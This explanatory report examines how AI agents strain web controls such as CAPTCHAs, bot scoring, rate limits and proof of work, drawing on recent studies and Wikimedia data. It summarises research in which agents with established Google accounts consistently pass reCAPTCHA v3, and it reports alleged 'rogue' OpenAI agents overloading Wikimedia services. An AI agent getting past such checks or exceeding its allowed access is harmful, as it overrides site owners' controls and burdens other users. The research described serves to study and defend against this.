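# How AI agents break web infrastructure built for human users

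## What websites assume about their visitors

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to complete multi-step tasks by browsing pages, filling in forms and calling online services. People now use agents to compare prices, book flights and buy things on websites built for human visitors. The owners of those sites control access with logins, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), rate limits (caps on how many requests one visitor may make in a given time), terms of service, and consent screens that ask a person to agree to tracking or to a purchase. They also publish robots.txt, a text file asking automated visitors to stay out of some or all of a site's pages. Most of these controls make sense only if a person is present. The exception is robots.txt, which is meant for programs, but older and simpler ones than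 AI agents.

### One visit, step by step

When someone buys a train ticket online, their browser sends the railway's server a request for a page. The request comes from an IP address, a number that usually shows whether the connection belongs to a household or a data centre. It also carries a few descriptive lines called headers. One of these, the user-agent string, gives the name and version of the visiting software. Nobody checks it, and Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, warns in its documentation that any program can send any string.

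Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that before 2024, site owners could identify programs by their user-agent strings, the reputation of their IP addresses, signs of a browser running without a screen, and request rates no human could reach. Sites assumed that a visitor whose browser looked ordinary and who moved at a human pace was human.

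The server answers with the page's HTML, which contains its text and structure. The browser then sends further requests, often dozens, for images, fonts, scripts and advertisements, and draws the result on the screen. The site owner assumes that a person will look at the page, and on many sites advertisers pay for everything on that assumption. Avani Wildani, a former head of AI research at Cloudflare, told Ma and Wong (2026), in *Bots outnumber humans online*, that billboards used to pay for the roads, "and now the trucks don't care about tourist traps". Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, distinguish agents that read the page's underlying structure from agents that work from screenshots, and some agents combine the two. Three writers at Cloudflare, Galilee, Papper and Galloni, are therefore too sweeping when they write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that an agent does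 not load the styling, look at the main picture or click the ads, even though it acts for a paying human. An agent working from screenshots does load the pictures, although it still has no use for the advertisements.

So far, nothing connects the woman's request for a second page to her request for the first. To link them, the server attaches a cookie to its response. A cookie is a piece of text, typically a long random identifier, which the browser stores and sends back with every later request to the same site. The server keeps a record of her journey and seat under that identifier. A session is the period during which the site treats successive requests as coming from one user, and the site assumes that user is one person.

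When a visitor logs in with a password, and perhaps a code from her phone, the server links the session to her account. A cookie then keeps her logged in for a while without the password, and anyone who has a copy of it can act as her until it expires. The site owner assumes that whoever holds the cookie is the person named on the account. The account also makes that person answerable, since the site has her name and card details and can suspend her if she misbehaves.

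Finally she ticks a box to accept the terms and presses "Pay". Her browser sends the form data and the cookie, and the server charges her card. The railway assumes that someone read the price and the conditions and meant to agree to them. Its log records which account bought the ticket and when, but not whether a person or a program pressed the button.

An agent working inside her browser could have carried out the whole sequence. Every request would have been valid under the protocol, with the right cookie and address, but the railway could no longer have inferred from those requests that a person had seen the page.

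### Three kinds of automated visitor

Public argument about "AI bots" tends to run together programs that do quite different things.

A training crawler fetches pages in bulk so that a company can train models on them. No user is waiting for the result. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot, and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Both companies run a second crawler that collects pages for search.

When someone asks an AI system a question, a retrieval fetcher downloads one or more web pages so the system can use their text in its answer. OpenAI's fetcher is ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's is Claude-User.

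A user-directed agent acts on a particular person's instruction and may press buttons, submit forms or spend money. Google lists Google-Agent as the name its hosted agents use when they navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request. Anthropic uses the name Claude-Agent for browsers on its own servers that complete tasks for users, and treats it separately from its crawlers and fetchers.

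These bots are easy to confuse because the same few companies run all of them and firms label them differently. DataDome, a bot-detection company, counts Meta's bulk crawlers as "AI agent traffic". Cloudflare's directory makes a more useful distinction in *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*. A bot has "direct" access if its operator controls it and "intermediary" access if end users can control it. ChatGPT agent has intermediary access.

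Whether a site should admit an automated visitor depends partly on who controls it. Pattison and colleagues argue that older bots mostly did things no human visitor could do, such as copying a competitor's entire price list, whereas developers can confine an agent to what its user is able and entitled to do in person. They conclude that a site which admits the user should ordinarily admit her agent. The argument holds only for agents that stay within those limits, and Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can also operate at a superhuman scale. The three kinds also differ in purpose, which is hard to infer from a server log. For example, an agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many sites, and the owner of a review site sees only the scraping.

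### How an agent reaches a site

Where an agent runs determines what a site owner can detect and bears on who legally made the visit.

Some agents run on the user's own device, either as an extension to an ordinary browser (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome) or as a complete browser (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet). Their requests go out over the user's home connection, and many carry the same generic user-agent string as any other browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome. They can also access whatever the browser holds, which *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists as including stored credentials, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts. One intermediate design is the separate browser Anthropic has given Claude inside its app. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, users now have finer control over which parts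 of their online identity the agent may use.

Other agents, such as Meta's personal agent Muse, use a browser on the developer's servers. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports DataDome's finding that 99.3% of sampled Muse requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, so they look like data-centre traffic to a site. Yet Muse behaves like a customer, with 8.9% of the sampled requests going to login, payment, account-creation, shopping-cart or form pages.

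A developer that runs an agent's browser can let websites verify its requests. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that OpenAI attaches a cryptographic signature to each request from its cloud browser, which a site can check against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. The cloud browser also starts without the user's saved logins, and OpenAI states that at launch it cannot sign in to websites or complete payments. But an agent running away from the user's device can still get access to the user's accounts. Pattison and colleagues describe users who give their login cookies to an agent, which then reaches paywalled and private pages.

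In the last route, the agent requests the raw text of a document or calls an API (a set of functions that a service offers to other software), without drawing a page. Coding agents do this constantly when they look up documentation. According to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), the payments company Stripe has reported that agents issue 70% of the commands used to get data through its API. Such calls can start on a company's servers or on a user's laptop, which can affect whether they are verifiable. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) matches Claude-User requests against Anthropic's published addresses, but leaves requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unverified when they come from users' own devices.

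The route an agent takes to a site matters legally because it affects whose machine sends the request and whose login it carries. In its suit against Perplexity, Amazon is already contesting whether the user's permission is enough without the site's.

### How much traffic is automated

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans online. Osmonbekov gives the figure as 57.5% of webpage requests. Thales, a French technology group that also sells bot protection, puts bots at 53% in its 2026 report and says they overtook humans in 2023. Each company measures only the traffic that passes through its own systems and classifies it with its own detection software.

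Bots' measured share of traffic depends as much on what is counted as on where it is counted. IBM's *The web's top user?* describes Cloudflare's number as a share of all HTTP requests, which would include every image and script, but this is probably a misreading. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The gap between the two figures probably exists because, as in the ticket example, a person's browser follows each page with dozens of smaller requests, while many bots take only the text. Counting only pages therefore raises the bots' share.

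Bot traffic also includes more than AI. Cloudflare's dashboard, *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, counts all non-human traffic, including search indexing and old-fashioned scrapers. For 2025, Cloudflare attributed 4.2% of requests for HTML pages to AI bots other than Googlebot, and 4.5% to Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training. Some writers misreport Cloudflare's figures. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, attribute to AI bots the majority that Cloudflare attributes to all bots. Wang and colleagues describe Cloudflare's 38.7% figure first as the share of leading websites that AI bots visited in 2024, and a page later as AI bots' share of web traffic.

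User-directed agents account for a small part even of AI traffic. HUMAN Security, another detection company, found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, a figure widely repeated in headlines, but the base was tiny. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from the company's data that agents produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, while training crawlers produced 68% over the year. More recently, DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, about half of them from two Meta crawlers. Browsers under an agent's control made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. If September held about a third of the quarter's requests, these browsers made roughly 0.7% of that month's total.

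Agent-browser traffic has grown on DataDome's network, but unevenly. Muse accounted for a third of September's agent-browser requests even though it became fully available only on September 22, while traffic from Comet fell by 65% between July and September. Akamai, which runs another large delivery network, saw agent activity decline in nearly every industry after the shopping week of late November 2025, which may be partly because the sales had ended.

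All of these counts probably miss the agents that most resemble people. Detection software counts visitors as automated if they identify themselves as such or match a known pattern. An agent in the user's own browser may do neither, because it has an ordinary user-agent string and a home IP address. When Wang and colleagues tested seven browsing agents, Cloudflare's system detected one. Missed agents are counted as humans, which makes the agents' share too low and the human share too high.

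The opposite error also occurs, because some programs use the names of well-known bots to get into sites that admit those bots. DataDome identified 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from Meta's main crawler and 7.9 million falsely labeled as coming from ChatGPT-User. A count by name therefore includes impostors and misses agents that give no name. Nobody has a good estimate of how many unnamed agents there are.

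Site owners have to set their rules without that number. The tools they rely on fail in different cases because each assumes something different about the visitor.

| Device | Assumption about the visitor | How an agent upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Only a person can solve the puzzle | Some agents can solve it, and those that stop may be running a real customer's errand |
| Non-interactive check (bot detection without a puzzle) | A normal browser on a home connection means a person | The agent operates that same browser |
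| Rate limit | One visitor reads at human speed | One question can set off some twenty searches |
| robots.txt | Automated visitors are crawlers working for a company | The agent visits because a particular user asked |
| Login and session | Whoever holds the cookie is the account holder | The agent uses the cookie, and the log shows only the user |
| Terms of service | A person can read the terms and accept them | The agent accepts terms its user may never see |
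| Consent screen | A person looks at the choice and makes it | The agent clicks whatever lets the task continue |

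## CAPTCHAs and bot detection

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a test that a computer can set and mark, and that most people can pass but current programs cannot. They offered a theory of why such tests might work and gave examples, including a 1999 online poll to choose the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

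By then the search company AltaVista was already using distorted characters to stop programs from registering web pages. Yahoo later adopted a distorted-word test from the Carnegie Mellon group to keep programs from opening email accounts in bulk.

### A problem that is hard for machines

Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η gives its owner a way to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's code is public, so an attacker lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as a win-win situation, because either the test keeps programs out or somebody breaks it and solves a useful problem in AI.

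"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" argues that nobody can prove a CAPTCHA is secure, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes the test. The paper also acknowledges that many AI researchers expected to solve every problem a CAPTCHA could be based on eventually. Until then, a site could replace a broken puzzle with a new one, or set several puzzles in a row to widen a small gap between the success rates of people and programs.

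Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and programs 30%. If a site sets five puzzles and requires at least four correct answers, about 92% of people and 3% of programs pass. If programs improve to 80% per puzzle, about 74% of them pass. The number of puzzles needed to tell people from programs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between their success rates, so halving the gap means setting about four times as many puzzles, and people would lose patience long before finishing them.

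The definition also covers only what a program can do alone. An attacker's program can pass the puzzle to a paid worker, so a correct answer doesn't show that the visitor is a person.

### From puzzles to scores

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers changed their puzzles as AI learned to solve them. Neural networks learned to read distorted text, so designers asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs. When image models could do that too, designers added small logic games. In the paper's tests of existing puzzles, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every "select the animal" task, and leading models solved 80% to 90% of a harder game in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.

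Puzzles also drive away site owners' customers, so providers developed non-interactive checks, which judge visitors by their browser, account and behaviour. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used products that together cover puzzles and non-interactive checks.

| Check | What the visitor sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha | A picture puzzle, in an easy or a hard version | Recognising objects, matching shapes, placing pieces |
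| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | A box marked "I'm not a robot", then an image grid if the background signals are inconclusive | Background signals first, then recognition |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | Nothing, unless the risk looks high enough to bring up the grid | The same |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | Behaviour and browser environment, combined into a score from 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A checkbox or nothing | Whether the browser environment looks genuine |

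Google suggests a passing score of 0.5 for version 3 of its reCAPTCHA. The site owner decides how to handle visitors who score lower, such as by refusing them or asking for a further login step.

Scoring is now the more common approach. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of the four products on about a tenth of them. Of those sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3 and 25% used v2. The true total is probably higher, because sites tend to put these checks on login and checkout pages, which the search did not cover. However, a site may load the software and ignore the score.

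### Testing the checks in use

Ousat and colleagues built seven login pages, one for each version of the four products, and kept them public for more than eight months so they would not look new. They then tried to get past the CAPTCHAs using seven commercial solving services and eight AI agents. A solving service takes a CAPTCHA from a customer and returns a response for the website, using human workers, software or both. The researchers counted a service's response as a success only if the product's own verification system accepted it. For the agents, they inspected the page each attempt ended on.

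Puzzles offered little protection against the paid services. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 of their trials. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha. Both always passed the easy version. One also always passed the hard version, and the other passed it in 58% of trials. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions. Against reCAPTCHA v3, however, the services reached the passing score in an average of only 23% of trials. Three never reached it, and the best did so in 63% of trials.

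A solving service's success seems to depend on whether a response produced on its own computers is good enough to pass. reCAPTCHA v3 scores the browsing session that produced the response, and a session on a solving service's computers usually has little history. Ousat and colleagues present the difference as one between puzzles and non-interactive checks, but Turnstile shows no puzzle, and in their own results the six services that supported it passed every time.

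Six of the agents, in the form their developers ship, also attempted each page 20 times. One of them, Perplexity's Comet, never got through because it declined every trial, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Its zeros reflect a safety policy rather than a lack of skill, and anyone designing a benchmark has to distinguish the two. The only agent that passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently ran as an extension in an ordinary Chrome browser signed in to a Google account.

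To find out why, the researchers ran each of four agents in four browser setups: the agent's own browser, Chrome's incognito mode, Chrome with a newly created Google account, and Chrome with an established account and its cookies and history. In the first three, reCAPTCHA v3 gave a score of 0.1. With the established account, the same agents scored 0.7 to 1.0 and succeeded on at least 18 of 20 attempts. In the few failures, the agent did not finish the login.

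A new account did not help, so reCAPTCHA v3 was evidently responding to accumulated history and not just to a signed-in browser. The experiment cannot show which part of that history mattered, and it appears to have used only one established account. It also tested only agents in the four browsers, not people. A person using an incognito window might also score 0.1. If so, the check would be detecting a lack of history rather than automation.

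Turnstile, one of the other two non-interactive checks, admitted one agent in all four browsers, another in none, and the remaining two in any ordinary copy of Chrome, with or without an account. Ousat and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to how each one produces clicks and keystrokes.

The paper's results for invisible reCAPTCHA v2 are inconsistent. In the results table and one passage, two of the four agents failed all 20 attempts even with the established account, but in a later passage and an appendix, every agent got in once it had that account. The table is safer to rely on, so the finding that the account alone decides the outcome holds only for reCAPTCHA v3.

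The language models in the study were old. Two of the agents were tested on the established account with four of these models, released in 2024 and 2025. They completed between 55% and 99% of logins, depending on the model and agent, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. Newer models would probably complete more logins and solve more puzzles, but there is less reason to expect a different result on reCAPTCHA v3, because changing the model did not affect whether a completed login passed.

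### A signal that anyone can have

Ousat and colleagues argue from these results that any check that shows no puzzle has to rely on something ordinary visitors already have, or it will turn customers away. But an attacker can also obtain anything that ordinary people can easily have. An established account costs something to acquire, but the attacker can reuse it on later attempts and on other sites. Raising the passing score does not help, because the agents already score as well as genuine users.

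The first part of the argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the signal is cheap at scale, which is what matters to a site facing millions of fraudulent logins. An account can lose its standing if its provider notices it logging in to thousands of websites a day. The study found no such loss after using its account for hundreds of logins on the researchers' own pages, but it did not test when Google would intervene. If Google intervenes early, an attacker needs a steady supply of established accounts, which raises the cost of each attempt again.

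reCAPTCHA v3 in effect sorts user-directed agents by where they run. An agent in a customer's own browser has her account and history, so it will probably pass. An agent working for the same customer in a fresh browser on its developer's servers may score only 0.1, even though she is just as willing to pay. The shop cannot tell from either score whether a person is present or whether the visit is honest.

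### Asking for a trusted device

As a remedy, Ousat and colleagues propose tying the check to something an attacker cannot copy. In device attestation, a phone or computer produces a cryptographic statement, backed by its hardware or manufacturer, that it is a genuine device running approved software. Apple and Google already offer this to app developers.

Google has begun to use phones in this way on the web. In April 2026 it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, which Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes as a platform for verifying bots, people and AI agents. Site owners can set separate rules for agents, including those that identify themselves with signed requests. When the system suspects fraud, the site can show a QR code for a person to scan with a phone. Zhen calls this challenge "AI-resistant" and says it is designed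 to make automated fraud uneconomic. He credits the whole platform with an average 51% reduction in account takeovers, but gives no pass rate for the QR code.

Phone attestation is open to the same objection as other trust signals, since attackers can buy the phones that ordinary people have. However, an attacker can copy a browser profile to many machines but would have to buy each additional phone, and Google could limit how many checks one phone may pass in a day. Without such a limit, the attacker can spread the price of a phone over any number of attempts, as with an account. Attestation also identifies the device rather than its user, so a worker paid to solve puzzles could be paid to scan codes instead.

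Google describes the phone check as an experimental preview and says people who cannot complete it can choose a visual or audio challenge instead. An attacker can presumably do the same, and the solving services passed reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles every time. Google could remove this option only by turning away people who have no suitable phone or cannot use one.

Many people have no suitable phone. An Android device needs Google Play Services, background software supplied with standard Android, and heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* warns that this could exclude versions of Android built without Google's software. CyberInsider reports that critics object because people will need devices and software approved by Google. It names GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS among the privacy-focused systems affected, which people choose in order to avoid Google.

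Kushnir (2026), writing on the blog of a competing CAPTCHA provider, compares the QR code to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal that Google withdrew in 2023. The proposal would have let websites request proof that a visitor's browser was running in an approved environment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "Chrome's Plan to DRM the Web", referring to the digital locks used on films and music. The comparison is only partly fair, because the QR code appears when a visit looks suspicious and the visitor can still ask for a puzzle. But if a lack of history counts as suspicious, people who block tracking will see the code more often than others.

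*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) discusses Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous cryptographic tokens which show that the holder has passed a check without revealing who the holder is. But a person can hand these tokens to an agent, so they don't prove that the visitor is human. Tying each token to its owner would discourage this, but it would also make it possible to track the owner across sites. Attestation involves the same tradeoff, since a check tied more firmly to one person or device is harder to lend but can reveal more about the user.

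InfoQ (2026) reports that Google is changing its role in reCAPTCHA from data controller to data processor, which makes each organisation that installs the product legally responsible for deciding how to use its visitors' personal data. A small shop that adds the check to its login page may not have expected this responsibility.

### Looking for new puzzles

Other researchers have returned to the original idea behind CAPTCHAs and looked for problems that people still solve better than machines. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA in real use. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognition, at about the cost and speed of a person. They did much worse when they had to locate a point precisely, reason about space over several steps, or keep track of something from one image to the next. Models often described the right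 target but gave coordinates that missed it.

*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested more recent models on ten types of puzzle. Each model clicked or dragged on a page, received the updated page after each action, and continued until it submitted an answer. Some puzzles also had a harder version. In another version, the page recorded the model's actions and accepted a correct answer only if those actions were a valid way of reaching it. For example, the model had to drag a jigsaw piece into place in one continuous motion.

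| Model | Standard puzzles | Harder versions | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The columns average different numbers of puzzle types, but comparing the same types gives a similar result. On the eight types for which Song and colleagues checked the actions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88.0% without the check and 23.8% with it. Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer distinguishes humans from these five models, which read it correctly at least 97% of the time. The best model's lowest score on a standard task was 55.5%, for clicking a series of icons in the right order. Song and colleagues wrote the rules for valid actions themselves and do not claim to reproduce commercial bot detection,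 so the last column shows a weakness in the models but does not measure how well any product works.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle around such weaknesses. Visitors might have to judge which layer of a picture is at the back, count holes, follow a moving object or mentally fold a box. People solved 98.8% of them, taking about 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and running the test cost $3,122. More reasoning helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest. In one jigsaw, the agent pressed "Submit" without trying to drag the piece.

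These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore bound to score low, so the low scores of other companies' models are better evidence that AI struggles with these puzzles. GPT-5.2 had the best result, but its scores for each type come in steps of 20%, which suggests that there were five puzzles per type and that it solved only about eight of 135.

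The software around the model also affected the scores. With the same model, one agent framework solved none of a smaller set of CAPTCHAs and another solved 4.4%. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Better tools for dragging and clicking could also raise the scores, even without better models.

Chong tried the simpler idea of drawing letters and digits out of rows of keyboard characters. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read any of the 500 strings in full. But Chong drew the strings with a public software library and its fonts, and a program written for those fonts might do much better than the language models. The 2003 definition requires a test to hold up even when the attacker knows exactly how it works.

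Even if no program can solve a puzzle, a bot's operator can still hire a worker to solve it. If people can solve it in half a minute, so can the worker. New puzzles could raise the price of each solution, since software could no longer supply it, but a site still couldn't assume that whoever solves the puzzle is the visitor.

*CAPTA*, a paper from November 2026, proposes that a site use its verification step to ask an agent carefully chosen questions and work out from the answers which language model is behind it. The tests covered four agents and seven models. A site could use the result to apply different rules to different models, but it would not learn who had sent the agent or why.

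### The burden on people

The formal definition of a CAPTCHA requires only that a certain fraction of people can pass, so some people may be unable to. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail a test based on colours. One of the 27 new puzzle types involves counting colours, and others depend on shadows, reflections or motion. The 98.8% success rate is an average from a small study and does not show how disabled people fared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people most, and suggest alternative formats for real deployments.

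Alternative CAPTCHA formats tend to be easier for machines too. Blind visitors usually depend on an audio version, which researchers have broken with off-the-shelf speech recognition, according to Ousat and colleagues. Chong added noise and overlapping voices to make audio harder, but found current models "surprisingly competent" at following them, and expects people listening in a second language to find the task difficult. Harder reasoning puzzles do not favour people either. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), participants needed 11 minutes to solve some puzzles, while an agent solved all of them in two to five minutes.

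Checks on behaviour carry a similar risk. A rule that requires a smooth mouse movement before each click may reject someone who uses a keyboard, a switch or voice control, because their software, like a bot, activates buttons without moving a pointer.

AI agents make this problem more common. A blind customer might use an agent to get through a checkout page that her screen reader cannot handle. If the shop then requires proof that a person is present, the agent has to stop and give her a picture puzzle, an audio puzzle or a QR code that she must find on the screen and scan with a phone.

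## Rate limits and the cost of serving agents

A rate limit protects a site's servers from overload and leaves capacity for other visitors, without the site having to decide who is a person. People read slowly, so a site owner can usually set the limit well above human speed and expect only programs to reach it.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The server gives each visitor a bucket, a counter that holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens per second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request or makes it wait. A visitor starts any period of t seconds with at most B tokens and gains at most rt more. The server therefore lets through at most B + rt requests in that time, so B limits the size of a burst and r limits the long-run average rate.

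Suppose a site sets the bucket size B to 20 tokens and the refill rate r to one token per second. A person who opens a page every 20 seconds uses one token, which is replaced a second later, so she never reaches the limit. An agent that requests 40 pages at 10 per second empties the bucket in a little over two seconds, after receiving 22 pages. The other 18 arrive at one per second, so the job takes 20 seconds instead of four. The agent's user may hardly notice the delay, but a crawler fetching a million pages would need more than 11 days.

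This example counts only pages. If the site counted every request, the person would hit the limit too, because her browser may request 60 images and scripts at once. Twenty would pass immediately, and the page would take another 40 seconds to finish loading.

A server that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit usually replies with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a Retry-After header giving the time to wait. *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, a documentation page for MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia uses, asks programs that receive no such header to wait at least five seconds or to lengthen the wait after each refusal, but nothing forces them to comply. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, complains in *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) that search crawlers used to slow down when a server returned errors, while many newer bots send requests as fast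 as they can.

### Counting by address or by account

To apply a limit, the server has to decide which requests come from the same visitor. The simplest method is to give each IP address one bucket. If 100 user-directed agents run on a developer's servers, they might all reach the site from one cloud address. If each opens a page every 20 seconds, as a person might, together they request five pages a second, but their shared bucket gains only one token a second. Once the initial 20 tokens are used up, four in five requests fail, and each agent gets a page about every 100 seconds.

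Now one of the agents starts requesting 10 pages a second. If every request has the same chance of getting a token, that agent takes about two-thirds of the tokens. Each of the other 99 gets a page roughly every five minutes, so the limit mostly hurts the agents that behaved well.

People share addresses too, so strict address limits can harm legitimate users. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic*, a planning document on the Foundation's public project tracker, says this happens on college campuses and with some internet providers, especially in the global south. It also says the limits are easy to bypass for anyone with a large network of computers. A scraper with 100 addresses has 100 buckets, so it can take 2,000 pages at once and 100 a second after that. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, crawler operators responded to stricter address limits by moving to residential proxies, companies that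 sell access to people's home and mobile connections. These networks can span hundreds of millions of addresses. The plan still keeps address limits because they are a very efficient defence against sudden floods of traffic.

Counting by account would give each of the 100 agents its own bucket, and the fast agent would exhaust only its own. But an agent that uses 50 accounts gets 50 buckets, and the traffic from each one looks moderate. Kumar and colleagues point out that fake accounts can overwhelm a service even if each is validly registered. Counting by account also doesn't work on sites that let people read without logging in.

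In March 2026 Wikimedia began limiting requests to its APIs across all its projects, with higher limits for clients that identify themselves better. An early version of the limits in MediaWiki's documentation allowed 500 requests an hour for a client known only by its IP address, 1,000 for a browser that is not logged in, and 10,000 for a logged-in bot. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) explains that about a third of API requests were unidentified and that the Foundation wanted to reduce this share.

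Some of the work of identification falls on volunteers. On the developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026), Sohom Datta objected to limiting tools that contributors use for moderation and asked whether he should set aside a week to add a new login method to his bots. The Foundation exempts bots that a wiki community has approved, so the work falls mainly on people who run smaller tools without that approval.

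The planning document also proposes counting server time against a client's rate limit. Each request would use some of the client's allowance on arrival and more when it finishes, depending on how long the server worked on it. A simple token bucket deducts the same amount for a page the server has ready as for a slow database search.

### What automated visitors cost Wikimedia

Some requests cost much more to serve than others. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots make 35% of page views but account for 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly visit popular pages, which are cached near them. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and the main data centres have to serve those. These percentages do not give a cost per visit, because the 65% covers only the most expensive requests.

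Petrillo and Müller also report that bandwidth use has grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. In a post reprinted by Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation attributes the growth to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. By March 2026 the Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its policies.

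All of these figures depend on recognising bots. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes a rise in visits in May and June 2025 that the Foundation first attributed to people. After updating its detection system, the Foundation attributed much of the rise to bots built to avoid detection.

The evidence on AI agents is thinner. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of structured facts. These numbers are small compared with billions of requests a day, but one complex database query can take far more computing power than serving one page.

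The Foundation believes this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. OpenAI has not independently verified that, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), engineers' notes from 7 May describe scrapers overloading the query servers at one data centre. Rate limiting reduced query timeouts, but the servers' copy of the data kept falling further behind. It is unclear whether this incident was the partial outage the Foundation described.

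The Foundation's account does not show that any user had sent OpenAI's agents, so their traffic is not evidence about user-directed agents. Pattison and colleagues blur the same distinction. They link reports of massively increased traffic to "early AI agents", but their example, PerplexityBot, is a crawler. Osmonbekov gives a figure closer to the load from user-directed agents. At Alpaca, a share-trading company, agents' share of monthly API calls apparently rose from a single-digit percentage in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. However, Alpaca's product is an API, and the figure does not show what the calls cost to serve.

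Platforms have also claimed, rather than measured, that an agent answering one user's query can cause 20 times the traffic of a person doing the same task. The ratio depends on what the platform counts. Suppose a person opens three pages and her browser sends 60 requests for each, or 180 in total. An agent that answers the same question by fetching only the text of 60 pages opens 20 times as many pages but sends a third as many requests. If those pages are spread evenly across 30 sites, each site receives only two requests.

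### Proof of work

Some sites use proof of work, which makes a visitor's browser do a calculation before the visitor can see a page. The server sends the browser a random string. The browser has to find a number that gives a result starting with k zeros in binary when it is combined with the string and put through a hash function (a calculation whose output looks random). The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2<sup>k</sup> attempts on average. The server can check the answer with a single calculation.

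With k = 20, the browser needs about a million attempts. A laptop that makes a million attempts a second would finish in about a second. A crawler that had to solve a new puzzle for each of 10 million pages would need about 2,800 hours of processor time, which would cost only about $110 at a rental price of 4 cents an hour. Raising k to 23 would increase the cost to nearly $900, but the laptop's owner would then wait about eight seconds, and someone with a phone a tenth as fast would wait well over a minute.

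The burden therefore falls heavily on people with old devices. Kumar and colleagues add that attackers with graphics processors or networks of hijacked computers can solve these puzzles easily. Agents that only read and write text cannot run the necessary software. An agent in its user's browser can pass as easily as the user can, using the battery of the user's device. Proof of work thus demands more computation from clients that make more requests, without trying to keep out automation. Unlike a fee per page, it earns the site nothing.

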